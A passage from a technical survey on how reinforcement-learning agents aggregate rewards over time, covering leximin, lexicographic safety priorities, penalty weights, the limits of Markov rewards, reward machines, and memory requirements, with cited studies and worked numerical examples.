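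$$J(s,\lambda) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\; J\big(s',\, \max\{\lambda,\, c(s,a,s')\}\big).$$

At the goal, $J = \lambda$. Suppose a robot must choose between a passage that costs 60 and one that costs either 20 or 90 with equal probability.

| Largest cost so far (λ) | Certain 60 | 20 or 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 60 | 65 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |

A robot that has lost nothing so far takes the gamble. One that has already had a loss of 40 does not, because a loss of 20 is now no better for it than a loss of 40, while a loss of 90 would still be worse. The agent that goes by its best reward had the opposite tendency, since a good reward in the past protected it from bad luck. An agent that goes by its worst reward gains nothing from outcomes better than its worst so far, so it tends to avoid a wide spread without anyone having to build in caution separately. At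 λ = 90, however, no available outcome can make matters worse, and the robot is indifferent between the passages.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a grid where the robot sometimes slips in the wrong direction. Every cell costs 20 except two gateways between the left and right sides, which cost 90 and 30. The robot used the gateway that costs 30, but in the run they report, it stepped on that cell five times before moving on. Some of this may have been slipping, but repeat visits also didn't raise its worst cost. A robot that has not yet crossed could even keep its worst cost at 20 by circling forever among the other cells. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with a limit of 200 steps and a penalty of a million for not finishing in time. They also use the sum of costs to choose between policies whose worst costs are equal.

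### After a bad step

The rule's main weakness is that after one bad step, it treats all futures that contain nothing worse than that step as equally good. If the first reward is −5, the rule ranks the histories (−5, 10, 10) and (−5, −5, 3) equally because both have a minimum of −5, though nobody would be indifferent between them. After one accident, an agent following this rule has no reason to avoid another that is equally bad.

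An agent in a deterministic environment can partly avoid this problem by ignoring the past. Cui and Yu's agent considers only the smallest reward still to come, so after the −5 it would choose the two 10s. But it has the same problem when a bad step lies ahead. If every route ends with a link of capacity 3, the agent is indifferent between all earlier links that carry at least 3.

A more thorough repair is to sort each history's rewards from worst to best and compare them lexicographically, starting with the worst rewards and moving to the next worst whenever there is a tie. Economists call this rule leximin and use it mainly to compare how well off different people are. In the example, both histories have a worst reward of −5, but the second-worst reward is 10 in the first history and −5 in the second, so leximin ranks the first history higher.

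Unlike the minimum, leximin is separable across time for histories of equal length. It compares two histories by the smallest reward that occurs a different number of times in each, and prefers the history with fewer copies of that reward. Adding the same reward to both histories raises its count by one in each, so the comparison doesn't change. An agent that uses leximin can therefore ignore its past when no chance is involved, and it can plan backwards if it keeps a sorted list of future rewards.

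If the rewards take only a few values and the number of steps is limited, leximin can be written as a sum. Suppose each step gets a rating from 1 to 5 and a history has at most nine steps. A step rated 1 gets a penalty of 10,000, and steps rated 2, 3, 4 and 5 get penalties of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. The digits of the total then count how often each rating occurred. The penalties for (1, 5, 5) total 10,002 and those for (1, 1, 3) total 20,100, so the history that leximin prefers has the lower total. No rescaling can turn the plain minimum into a sum, for the same reason that none works for the maximum.

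If rewards can be any number, leximin cannot be written as a sum of transformed rewards, because it violates continuity. It ranks (1, 1000) above (1, 1), but it ranks (1, 1) above (0.999, 1000), and would do so however small the drop below 1. Under both leximin and the plain minimum, even an enormous gain cannot make up for a slightly worse worst moment. That makes sense when the worst moment is a crash but seems excessive when it is a mild inconvenience.

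## What if some rewards take absolute priority over others?

Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst moment, but a designer is more likely to want to give absolute priority to one kind of reward. For example, a delivery robot might put avoiding collisions first and saving time second, so that no amount of time saved makes up for one more collision. Such an agent receives a list of rewards at each step instead of a single number.

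### Priority between kinds and between times

Suppose the robot gets −1 for each collision and −1 for each minute, and can take one of two routes with three stages.

| Route | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back streets | (0, −5) | (0, −9) | (0, −6) | (0, −20) |
| Main road | (0, −3) | (−1, −2) | (0, −3) | (−1, −8) |

The robot compares the collision totals first and chooses the back streets, although they take 12 minutes longer. It still adds rewards over time, but it keeps a separate total for each kind and has no single scale on which a collision is worth some number of minutes.

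More than two levels of priority are possible. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first minimises its expected violations of norms, then its departures from norms that other considerations override, and only then maximises its task reward.

If earlier rewards take absolute priority over later ones, the agent ranks two sequences by the first reward on which they differ, without adding. This is the dictionary order from the first section. Few designers would want it, so the rest of this section is about priority between kinds of reward.

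### Why one number is not enough

No formula can turn every pair of totals into one score that preserves their order when the first total takes absolute priority. Suppose a function $f$ did this for all pairs $(x, y)$ of numbers between 0 and 1. For each $x$, the pair $(x, 1)$ beats $(x, 0)$, so there is a gap between the scores $f(x,0)$ and $f(x,1)$. The gaps for different values of $x$ can't overlap, because if $x'$ is larger than $x$, even $(x', 0)$ beats $(x, 1)$. Every gap contains a fraction of whole numbers, so we could label each $x$ with a different fraction. But there are too many numbers between 0 and 1 for that, because they can't be put in an endless numbered list as fractions can.

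The argument depends on the first entry varying continuously. If the robot counts whole collisions and every trip takes less than 1,000 minutes, it can rank all trips correctly by giving each trip 1,000 points per collision and one per minute, with the lowest score best. This no longer works when outcomes depend on chance, because the robot then compares expected numbers of collisions. These can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no fixed number of points per collision is always enough.

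*Beyond Scalar Rewards*, by Mehran Shakerinava, Siamak Ravanbakhsh and Adam Oberman, restates Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem about expected utility without the continuity axiom. If preferences between gambles are complete, transitive and satisfy independence, then each outcome has a list of utilities, and the agent prefers the gamble whose list of expected utilities is lexicographically higher. If continuity also holds, the list has one entry. The money pumps discussed earlier exploit violations of completeness, transitivity and independence. A lexicographic order satisfies all three, so they give no reason to avoid one.

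The utilities are less fixed than in the ordinary theorem. We can change the zero and unit of each entry, and also add any multiple of a higher entry to a lower one, without changing the ranking. For example, (0.9, 5) ranks above (0.9, 4). Adding 100 times the first entry to the second gives (0.9, 95) and (0.9, 94), which rank the same way because the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal.

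The restated theorem covers finite lists, which are always enough when there are finitely many outcomes. Priority between times needs one entry per step, so the theorem doesn't cover it if histories can be arbitrarily long.

### Safety first

Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many entries the list needs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman add an axiom, Safety First, that leads to exactly two. It requires that any gamble with some chance, however small, of a designated disastrous outcome be worse than every gamble with no chance of it. This violates continuity. If one safe prospect is better than another, mixing any chance of disaster into the better one makes it the worse of the two. With no chance of disaster it remains better, so no mixture of it with disaster is exactly as good as the other prospect.

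If preferences among safe gambles satisfy continuity, a safe outcome has utility $(0, u)$ and the disaster has utility $(-1, 0)$. The first entry of a gamble's utility is then minus the probability of disaster.

For sequences, they also assume memorylessness, so that past steps never change the ranking of futures, except that some steps can end everything. Let $t$ be an ordinary step with task reward $r$ and multiplier γ, and let $h$ be the uncertain future after it. Then

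$$u(t \cdot h) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ r \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ r & \gamma \end{pmatrix} u(h).$$

Suppose $r = 3$ and γ = 1, and the future has a 10% chance of disaster and otherwise brings a reward of 10. The future's utility is (−0.1, 9). The formula gives −0.1 for the first entry and 3 − 0.3 + 9 = 11.7 for the second. This second entry is correct because the agent has a 90% chance of a safe history worth 13, and 0.9 × 13 = 11.7. The formula subtracts 0.3 because the reward of 3 doesn't count in a history that ends in disaster.

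The matrix is triangular, with a zero in the top right corner, so task rewards never affect the safety entry. In longer lists too, a higher entry may affect a lower one but not the reverse. If the agent also satisfies temporal γ-indifference with one discount factor for all steps, the matrix reduces to that factor, and each entry is an ordinary discounted sum.

Engineers more often handle safety with a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping expected harm within a limit. Suppose a slow route has a reward of 4 and no risk, a fast route has a reward of 10 and a 2% risk, and the limit is a 1% risk. The best constrained policy chooses between the routes by a fair coin toss, which gives an expected reward of 7 and a risk of 1%, while a lexicographic agent that puts safety first always takes the slow route.

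The coin toss shows that the constrained agent violates independence. It prefers the slow route to the fast one, which breaks the limit, but it also prefers an even mixture of the two to the slow route. Its best policy can depend on where it starts, too. A finite lexicographic MDP always has a policy that involves no randomness and is best from every state, provided that all the multipliers on the matrix's diagonal are below 1. (The safety entry above has a multiplier of exactly 1, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.)

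### How agents learn an order of priorities

In the simplest method, the agent estimates how much of the top-priority reward each action in its current state will lead to and discards every action that falls short of the best. It then compares the remaining actions by the second reward, assuming it will filter actions the same way in later states.

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with an ass halfway between two plates of food. If it goes to eat from one, the other may be stolen. They give eating priority but cap its value at the amount the ass needs to survive. All policies that reach the cap tie, and the ass picks the one with the fewest thefts. As they point out, the second criterion is useful only when the first has several best solutions, and without the cap it rarely would.

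Thresholds of this kind cause problems in tasks with many steps. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study a maze where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid penalty squares. Suppose the goal is worth 10, the threshold is 10 and γ = 0.9. A move that reaches the goal immediately is worth 10, but from one square further back the best move is worth only 9. The agent is therefore below its threshold until the final move, and it walks through the penalty squares. Without a discount, every move that keeps the goal within reach is worth 10, so the agent has no reason to move to the goal.

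Another problem is that the method doesn't count past rewards, even though an agent that needs a total of 10 and already has 8 should be satisfied with 2 more. The ordinary Bellman equation therefore fails once there are thresholds, as it did for the maximum and the minimum.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, replace the threshold with slack, the amount of a higher-priority reward that the agent may give up. In their example, a car can drive itself on some roads. An alert driver wants to arrive quickly but might accept a small delay to do less driving. A tired driver's first priority is to use the roads where the car drives itself, with no slack, so the order of priorities depends on the state.

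Their algorithm solves the problem for the first reward, keeps every action whose value is within η of the best, and then solves it for the second reward using only those actions. Small losses accumulate. If the agent gives up η at every step, the discounted total is

$$\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \cdots = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

They set η = (1 − γ)δ to keep the total loss below δ. With γ = 0.99, a driver who accepts a total loss of 10 minutes gets a slack of 0.1 minutes per step. This is a worst-case guarantee, and Tercan and Prabhu say that a slack this small is usually too tight to allow what the user wants.

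*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2022) presents two families of learning algorithms and proves that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. The first filters actions with a very small tolerance. The second adjusts the policy directly, raising a lower-priority reward while penalising any drop in the higher ones.

Other methods use each reward's gradient, the direction of policy change that raises that reward fastest. Suppose the gradient for safety is (1, 0) and the gradient for speed is (−1, 1). Following the speed gradient would reduce safety. Projecting it onto the directions that don't reduce safety gives (0, 1), which raises speed and leaves safety unchanged, at least for very small steps. Real steps are larger, so Tercan and Prabhu leave a margin by keeping the direction some angle away from those that reduce safety. They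 tested the method on two mazes, with 10 training runs on each. It produced policies that succeeded at least 90% of the time in 7 runs on one maze and 4 on the other.

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the projection up to 20 times faster than general-purpose software. Each update trains on a random number of the top priorities, so that the lower ones don't crowd out the higher ones early in training. In a simulation, the agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order of priority. After a million steps it did all three. Two earlier methods, one of them Tercan and Prabhu's, collected more reward for reaching the goal but hit the obstacle. In a version with two goals, swapping the goals' priorities made the agent go round the other side of the obstacle.

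Some methods called lexicographic use a weaker priority. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on recorded data, first to reduce a safety cost and then to raise its reward. In the second phase, the cost only has to stay below a limit. The table gives averages over seven simulated tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.40 | 0.01 |
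| LSPC-O | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.61 | 0.50 |

LexiSafe has the highest reward while staying within the limit, which is what Yang and colleagues wanted. But a strict lexicographic order would rank it last of the three.

### When every action carries some risk

Giving safety strict priority works well when several options are exactly equally safe, as they are for an agent that can stay well clear of an obstacle. This is rare outside simulations. Every route through a city carries some chance of a collision, and no two routes carry exactly the same chance. If one route has a risk of 0.10000% and another 0.10001%, a delivery robot must take the first even if it is three hours slower, so a reward for speed never affects its choice. If the robot can stay in the depot, where the risk is lower still, it will never make a delivery.

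The problem is worse when the agent has to learn the risks, because its estimates will almost never be exactly equal even when the true risks are. If the estimates are accurate to within 0.01 percentage points, the choice between the two routes depends on random error.

Wray and colleagues introduced slack because they found strict priority too rigid when a minimal risk brings a large saving. But slack can make preferences circular, for example when the agent may give up one percentage point of safety.

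| Option | Risk of disaster | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 5 |
| C | 2% | 10 |

In a choice between A and B, the difference in risk is within the slack, so the agent takes B for the reward. Between B and C, it takes C for the same reason. Between C and A, the difference in risk is too large, so it takes A. Someone could charge it a fee for each swap, as the dean charged the job candidate. If all three options are available, it takes B. Removing A, which it wasn't going to take, makes it switch to C, because B, the safest remaining option, has a risk of 1%.

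This doesn't count against slack that only allows for errors in the estimates. An agent that can't tell whether two routes differ in risk may reasonably choose the faster one. But that kind of slack should shrink as the estimates improve, and then the original problem returns.

A fixed threshold avoids the circle. If any risk up to 1% is acceptable, A and B tie on safety, and the agent ranks B first, A second and C last. But it still violates independence in the same way as the constrained agent. It prefers A to C, yet it prefers an even mixture of A and C to A, because the mixture has a risk of 1% and an expected reward of 5.

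Another reply is to use coarse categories, such as treating any risk below 0.1% as zero. If the agent applies this rule to each action separately, the ignored risks add up. A thousand independent actions, each with a risk of just under 0.1%, have about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. If the agent applies the rule to the whole history, it has a threshold for total risk. Coarser categories of harm don't help either. Treating scratches and bruises alike produces ties between injuries that are sure to happen, but the probability of an injury can still take any value.

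Slack makes the lower priorities count by giving up transitivity, and thresholds do so by giving up independence. Both axioms have better support than continuity. If a designer is willing to accept some extra risk for a large enough gain, it is simpler to admit that the two can be traded and choose a rate of exchange.

### A large enough penalty

In any one finite MDP, a high enough price reproduces the lexicographic choice exactly. There are finitely many policies that involve no randomness, and one of them maximises any weighted sum of the two rewards. Suppose the safest has a 0.1% chance of disaster, the next safest has 0.3%, and expected task rewards never differ by more than 50. If a disaster costs more than

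$$\frac{50}{0.003 - 0.001} = 25{,}000,$$

every policy that isn't the safest loses more on safety than it can gain on the task. Among equally safe policies, the penalty cancels and the task reward decides.

Xue, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Lower Bound*, use a related quantity in one-step choices that an agent repeats while learning about its options. Their λ limits how much lower-priority reward any option can gain over the best option for each unit of higher-priority reward it loses. With two rewards, any weight above λ on the higher-priority one gives the lexicographically best option the largest weighted sum. Knowing λ also speeds up learning, because an option that does much worse than another on the lower-priority reward can be best only if it does noticeably better on the higher-priority one. The agent can often rule out such an option early.

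No single penalty works in every MDP. For any penalty $w$, there can be an environment where the agent can increase its reward by 1 by raising the probability of disaster by $1/(2w)$. This raises the expected penalty by only $1/2$, so an agent that sums rewards and penalties will accept the risk, while a lexicographic agent will refuse it.

If an agent has a continuous range of actions, even a single environment can be enough that no finite penalty weight makes it act as a lexicographic agent would. Suppose it chooses a speed $v$ between 0 and 1, with a reward of $v$ and a risk of $v^2$. The weighted sum $v - wv^2$ is highest at $v = 1/(2w)$, which is small for a large $w$ but never zero, whereas the lexicographic agent minimizes risk first and so chooses $v = 0$.

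A designer who knows the environment can therefore use an ordinary sum, provided the penalty suits that environment. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) cites a method by Nangue Tasse and colleagues that sets the penalty from the environment's controllability and diameter, so that the best policy minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

Even when a suitable penalty exists, an algorithm with limited data may not find the best policy for it. In a driving simulation, Yang and colleagues tried crash penalties from 10 to 5,000 times as large as the penalty for speeding. Larger penalties didn't reliably reduce crashes, and none of the resulting agents was as safe as the one that LexiSafe trained in phases. Training in phases can therefore be the better method even when the designer's preferences fit on a single scale.

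### Higher and lower goods

Philosophers have asked whether some human goods have this kind of priority. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that some pleasures are of a higher quality than others, because people who know both kinds wouldn't give up the higher for any quantity of the lower that "their nature is capable of". That qualification limits the comparison to the finite amount of lower pleasure a person can experience, so a large finite weight on the higher pleasure would explain the preference just as well as absolute priority.

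James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), distinguished two claims. One is that any amount of a higher good, however small, is better than any amount of a lower one. The other, which he found more plausible, is that enough of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz later called the first strong superiority and the second weak superiority.

The difference disappears if each unit of a good always adds the same value. If one concert were no better than $m$ snacks, ten concerts would be no better than $10m$ snacks. So if ten concerts are better than any number of snacks, one concert must be too.

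Both claims face an objection based on small steps. Imagine a series of pleasures that starts with a great concert and ends with a snack, each only slightly worse than the one before. It seems that enough of a slightly worse pleasure could always make up for its lower quality. But in *Millian Superiorities* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that if the first pleasure is even weakly superior to the last, then somewhere in the series enough of one pleasure is better than any amount of the next. Otherwise, for any amount of the first pleasure, some amount of the second would be at least as good, some amount of the third would be at least as good as that, and so on down to the snack. Avoiding their conclusion means denying that the amounts can all be compared or that the comparisons are transitive.

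The break can be milder than it sounds, because no neighbouring pair has to be strongly superior. Suppose $n$ units of three goods have these values:

| Good | Value of $n$ units | One unit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3n$ | 3 | None |
| B | $4 - 3/n$ | 1 | 4 |
| C | $2 - 1/n$ | 1 | 2 |

One unit of A is better than any amount of C. But four units of B, worth 3.25, are better than one of A, and two units of C, worth 1.5, are better than one of B. A's superiority over C builds up over two smaller steps, from C to B and from B to A.

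If each unit adds a fixed value, this gentler descent is impossible, and at some point a single unit of one good must outweigh any amount of the next good, which is only slightly worse. A designer who gives avoiding deaths absolute priority over avoiding scratches faces the same problem. In a series of injuries that get slightly milder at each step, one injury must outweigh any number of the slightly milder injuries that come next.

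The three goods have ordinary numerical values, so an agent can maximise their expected value without violating continuity. It would never exchange a certain unit of A for any amount of C, but it would exchange a 50% chance of a unit of A, worth 1.5, for three certain units of C, worth about 1.67. An agent can therefore refuse to trade one good for another when both are certain, yet still give up a chance of the first to get the second.

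A designer could use this for the delivery robot by capping the total value of saved time at 1 and setting the penalty for a collision at 10,000. No amount of saved time would then justify a guaranteed collision, but the robot would accept an extra collision risk of up to 0.01% for a large enough saving. It would have to track the time it had already saved, because the cap makes each further minute worth less.

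## Can a whole sequence be judged without scoring its steps?

Many everyday goals depend on the past, as the delivery robot's capped goal does. Suppose a robot guides visitors through two rooms of a museum and tells one of two jokes, A or B, in each. Its owner doesn't mind which joke comes first but doesn't want the robot to repeat itself.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Let the robot's state be the room it is in. A Markov reward then pays $x_A$ or $x_B$ for the joke in the first room and $y_A$ or $y_B$ for the joke in the second, with any discount already included. Telling A and then B must beat telling A twice, and telling B and then A must beat telling B twice:

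$$x_A + y_B > x_A + y_A, \qquad x_B + y_A > x_B + y_B.$$

The first inequality requires $y_B > y_A$ and the second requires $y_A > y_B$, so no Markov reward expresses the owner's goal. The same conflict arises in Bowling and colleagues' earlier example, where the designer wanted different actions in two situations.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure. They consider three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories. For each, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

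Another of their examples is a robot that may cross a grid in any of the four directions but must never change direction. The difficulty here is partly a technicality. A policy that goes up in the starting column and right everywhere else behaves exactly like "always up" from the start, so no reward can rank it lower, but no owner would want it ranked lower. If every move succeeds, a designer can give a reward of -1 for any move that doesn't lead directly away from the starting square, and the robot will behave as intended. The difficulty becomes real if the wind can blow the robot onto a square that it might have reached while walking either up or right, because its position then no longer shows which way it was going.

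Abel and colleagues drew random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, no Markov reward could express some of the tasks. These failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. A designer can check a task in advance with a linear program, which either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The designer must also know where the agent will work, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward is suitable in all of them.

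Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), set a stricter test. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, since training rarely finds the best one. They prove that a single Markov reward can combine several rewards in this way only if the designer's objective amounts to a weighted sum of the expected returns. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes lexicographic priority, raising the lowest of several returns, and counting how many returns meet a target. The large penalties from the previous section can still pick out the best lexicographic policy in a finite MDP, but they rank some other policies incorrectly.

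Their second result is that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all endless histories in the same way, their returns can differ only in their zero point and unit. A designer therefore can't make an agent cautious by finding a new reward whose return is, for instance, the logarithm of the old return. The result depends on ties between histories, which determine the relative sizes of the rewards. With γ = 0.5, for example, a reward of 1 now is as good as a reward of 1 at every later step, because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ⋯ = 1. The result also rules out exponential utility, which fitted the five axioms earlier only because the discount could change from step to step.

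Skalse and Abate also discuss goals such as "always be able to return to the start", which they call modal. These depend on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. Two robots may walk down identical corridors and stop at the same spot, but only one may have an unlocked door behind it. A designer who knows the building can penalize the robot for entering dead ends, but the penalties will be wrong once someone locks another door.

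### Languages for whole histories

Designers don't have to use Markov rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramani, Williams and colleagues, compares 17 ways of stating a goal and works out, for every pair, whether one can express everything the other can. Two of the 17 are particularly relevant to the museum guide.

A statement in linear temporal logic is either true or false of an entire history. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The owner can write "always, if this joke is A, the next joke is not A", and the same for B. The agent then maximises the probability that both statements are true, and nobody has to score any single joke.

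A reward machine keeps the sum of rewards but adds a small memory. It has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them according to what happens, and those moves determine the rewards. The guide's machine has three states: "no joke yet", "last joke was A" and "last joke was B". It gives a reward of 1 when it moves between the second and third states, in either direction, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of these rewards.

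Temporal formulas and rewards can each express goals that the other can't. A temporal formula gives every history a 1 or a 0, so when nothing is left to chance it can't rank three policies in strict order, such as (1, 3, 5) first, (4, 4) second and (0, 6) last. But it can rule out lapses entirely. Suppose an agent that acts forever has a small, constant chance of dropping a vase at each step. The probability that it never drops one is 0 however small that chance is, but jumps to 1 if the chance is exactly 0. The value of a discounted sum changes only slightly when a policy changes slightly, so neither Markov rewards nor reward machines can reproduce the jump.

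More permissive languages can express almost anything. One of them scores a history by applying a function to its discounted return. This sounds like a modest extension of the sum, but Subramani and colleagues prove that it can represent every possible utility of a history. To see why, suppose that a designer labels each kind of step with a digit from 1 to 9 and sets γ = 0.1. The history (1, 3, 5) then has a return of

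$$1 + 0.1 \times 3 + 0.01 \times 5 = 1.35,$$

which spells out the whole history. A function that can treat 1.35 and 1.36 in completely different ways can give any verdict at all, and the sum serves only as a filing system. Subramani and colleagues argue that none of the 17 languages is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

### Two aims with different patience

An agent may need to consider the past even if each of its aims is an ordinary discounted sum. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. The agent is impatient about play, with a discount factor of 0.5, but patient about work, with a factor of 0.9. It adds the two discounted sums.

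| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent decides to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table and makes the same decision, so it plays every day and ends up with the worst plan of the four.

Pitis proves that no choice of Markov rewards can solve this problem in general. He assumes that the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that today's plans agree with tomorrow's preferences, and that the agent is indifferent whenever each of its aims is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent must then value futures by a weighted sum $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$. Suppose two futures differ by $\Delta_1$ on the first aim and $\Delta_2$ on the second. Putting the same step in front of both multiplies each difference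 by that aim's own discount factor. For the combined value to have a single factor γ, we need

$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2 = \gamma\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2).$$

This holds for all differences only if $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = \gamma$. A household robot that serves a patient wife and an impatient husband would have the same difficulty.

His solution is to let the reward depend on the past through one extra number for each aim. In the example, these numbers can be the weights that the original plan gives to the current day. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing again would add 0.25, but putting off work would lower its value by 0.27, from 2.70 to 2.43, so the agent works as planned. The agent only needs to keep track of the date here, because its goal is still a sum over days, with weights that depend on the date.

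### Paying for changes in the verdict

The first section mentioned a way to turn any utility of histories into a sum of rewards. If $h$ is the history so far and $t$ is the next step, Bowling and colleagues set the reward to

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

Write $h_k$ for the first $k$ steps of a history and give the empty history a utility of 0. When we add the rewards, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the last one remains:

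$$u(h_1) + [u(h_2) - u(h_1)] + \cdots + [u(h_n) - u(h_{n-1})] = u(h_n).$$

The table applies this to the path (1, 3, 5) under four rules.

| Rule | What the agent remembers | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Largest reward so far | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| Minimum | Smallest reward so far | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Mean | Count and total | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Product | Product so far | 1, 2, 12 | 15 |

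Nägele and colleagues, whose rewards for beating the previous maximum appeared earlier, also give a general construction. They add a memory to the state, update it after every reward, and calculate a new reward from the memory and the latest original reward. They prove that the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected verdict on the original sequence for every policy, not just the best one. Standard algorithms therefore keep all their guarantees, even when outcomes depend on chance. Unlike Tang and colleagues' recursion, which works backwards from a summary of future rewards, this construction updates a summary of past rewards at each step.

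A two-step example shows why the agent needs the memory. The agent wants to maximize the expected minimum of its two rewards. Its first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and it then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

| First reward | Expected minimum with the certain 0 | Expected minimum with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
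| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |

An agent that remembers its first reward gambles after a 1 and takes the 0 after a −1, which averages −0.15. Cui and Yu's update has no such memory and always takes the 0, which averages −0.5. Most of that gap comes from the update rather than the lack of memory, because an agent with no memory could average −0.2 by always gambling.

The construction can only be as useful as the goal it starts from. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to invest in the same 11 stock-market sectors that Tang and colleagues used, with either the exact Sharpe ratio or a standard step-by-step approximation of it as the goal. In the training years, agents trained on the exact ratio averaged a Sharpe ratio of 13.33, compared with 10.51 for those trained on the approximation. In later test years, the averages were only 0.51 and 0.53, because the agents had learned details specific to the training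 years.

### Is everything a sum, then?

The dispute over aggregation rules is about more than words, even if every rule can be written as a sum. The rewriting starts from $u$, so someone must already have judged the whole history by other means. The rewards assigned to each step are derived from that judgement, so they don't justify it.

The rewards also needn't reflect the merit of individual steps. Suppose an examiner reads a three-page essay and gives it 70. We can assign a reward of 0 to each of the first two pages and 70 to the last, and the sum is correct even though the examiner never scored a page. The intermediate utilities cancel in the sum, so we can choose them freely. *Utility versus Reward function*, an essay that compares the two ways of stating a goal, uses a different choice for histories of limited length: the value of an unfinished history is the expected utility if the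 agent follows some fixed policy from then on.

*Utility versus Reward function* shows that an agent maximising these rewards chooses the same policies as one maximising the original utility. If the examiner expects a mark of 60 before starting, 62 after the first page, 66 after the second and 70 at the end, the payments are 2, 4 and 4, which add up to 10, the final mark minus the initial expectation. Since that expectation is the same whatever the student writes, subtracting it doesn't affect which essay is best. The equivalence assumes that the agent calculates these expectations exactly.

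An agent that receives its whole reward at the end gets no information about which steps helped, and Ren and Xie's result on unbroken success shows how many recorded runs it may need. Rewards along the way can give more guidance, but someone has to be able to judge unfinished work. The same essay suggests that utilities are more useful to a designer who knows what the ideal outcome looks like, and rewards to one who knows which moves are good.

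So we can judge a whole sequence without scoring its steps, and then turn that judgement into a sum. The rules differ in how much memory and computation this takes. An agent with Markov rewards needs to know only its current state. In the general case, as Bowling and colleagues point out, the new reward requires the agent to remember its entire history, and an agent with limited resources may be unable to compute it.

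### How much must the agent remember?

Nägele and colleagues' construction always works if the agent stores every reward it has received, but the state then grows with each step. The state can stay the same size if the verdict can be calculated from a fixed-length list of numbers that is updated after each reward. All the rules in the table of payments meet this condition.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, looks for the smallest memory that will do. The method is to decide which histories the agent can safely treat as the same. Two histories of equal length merge if they meet three conditions:

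- They end in the same physical state.
- Every plan for the future has the same value after one as after the other.
- They still meet these conditions after any identical next step.

The third condition prevents an agent from merging histories that it will later need to tell apart. For example, two histories might give every plan the same value on average, but only because one is better if it rains tomorrow and the other is better if it doesn't.

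If nothing else about the past matters, the wine drinker from the discussion of rationality needs to remember only whether there was wine yesterday, so all histories with the same answer merge. For an agent that judges a sequence by its largest reward, (1, 3) and (3, 2) merge if they end in the same state, because both have a maximum of 3. The histories (1, 3) and (1, 4) stay separate, because if the largest later reward is 2, their maxima will still be 3 and 4. An agent that values only the discounted sum of rewards still to come can merge all histories of the same length that end in the same state.

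Haskell proves that this memory is minimal, meaning that an agent can work it out from any other memory that lets it evaluate plans step by step. If the merged state also determines which actions are available, a Bellman equation on the merged histories gives a policy as good as any that uses the full history. These theorems cover a finite number of steps and assume that more reward now is strictly better when the future is equally good. The maximum violates that assumption, since a reward below the highest so far adds nothing, but the merging rule still finds the right memory for it.

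If every difference between two histories matters to some plan, no histories can be merged, and even the smallest sufficient memory must keep everything. In a particular environment, though, the agent may need less memory to act well than to evaluate every possible plan. Suppose its only remaining choice is the earlier one between a gamble on 12 or 0 and a gamble on 9 or 7. It doesn't need to remember its exact best reward so far, only whether that reward is above 4.

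### What one extra number can do

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study agents that remember their accumulated reward, which they call the stock. After a reward $r$, the stock changes from $c$ to

$$c' = \frac{c + r}{\gamma}.$$

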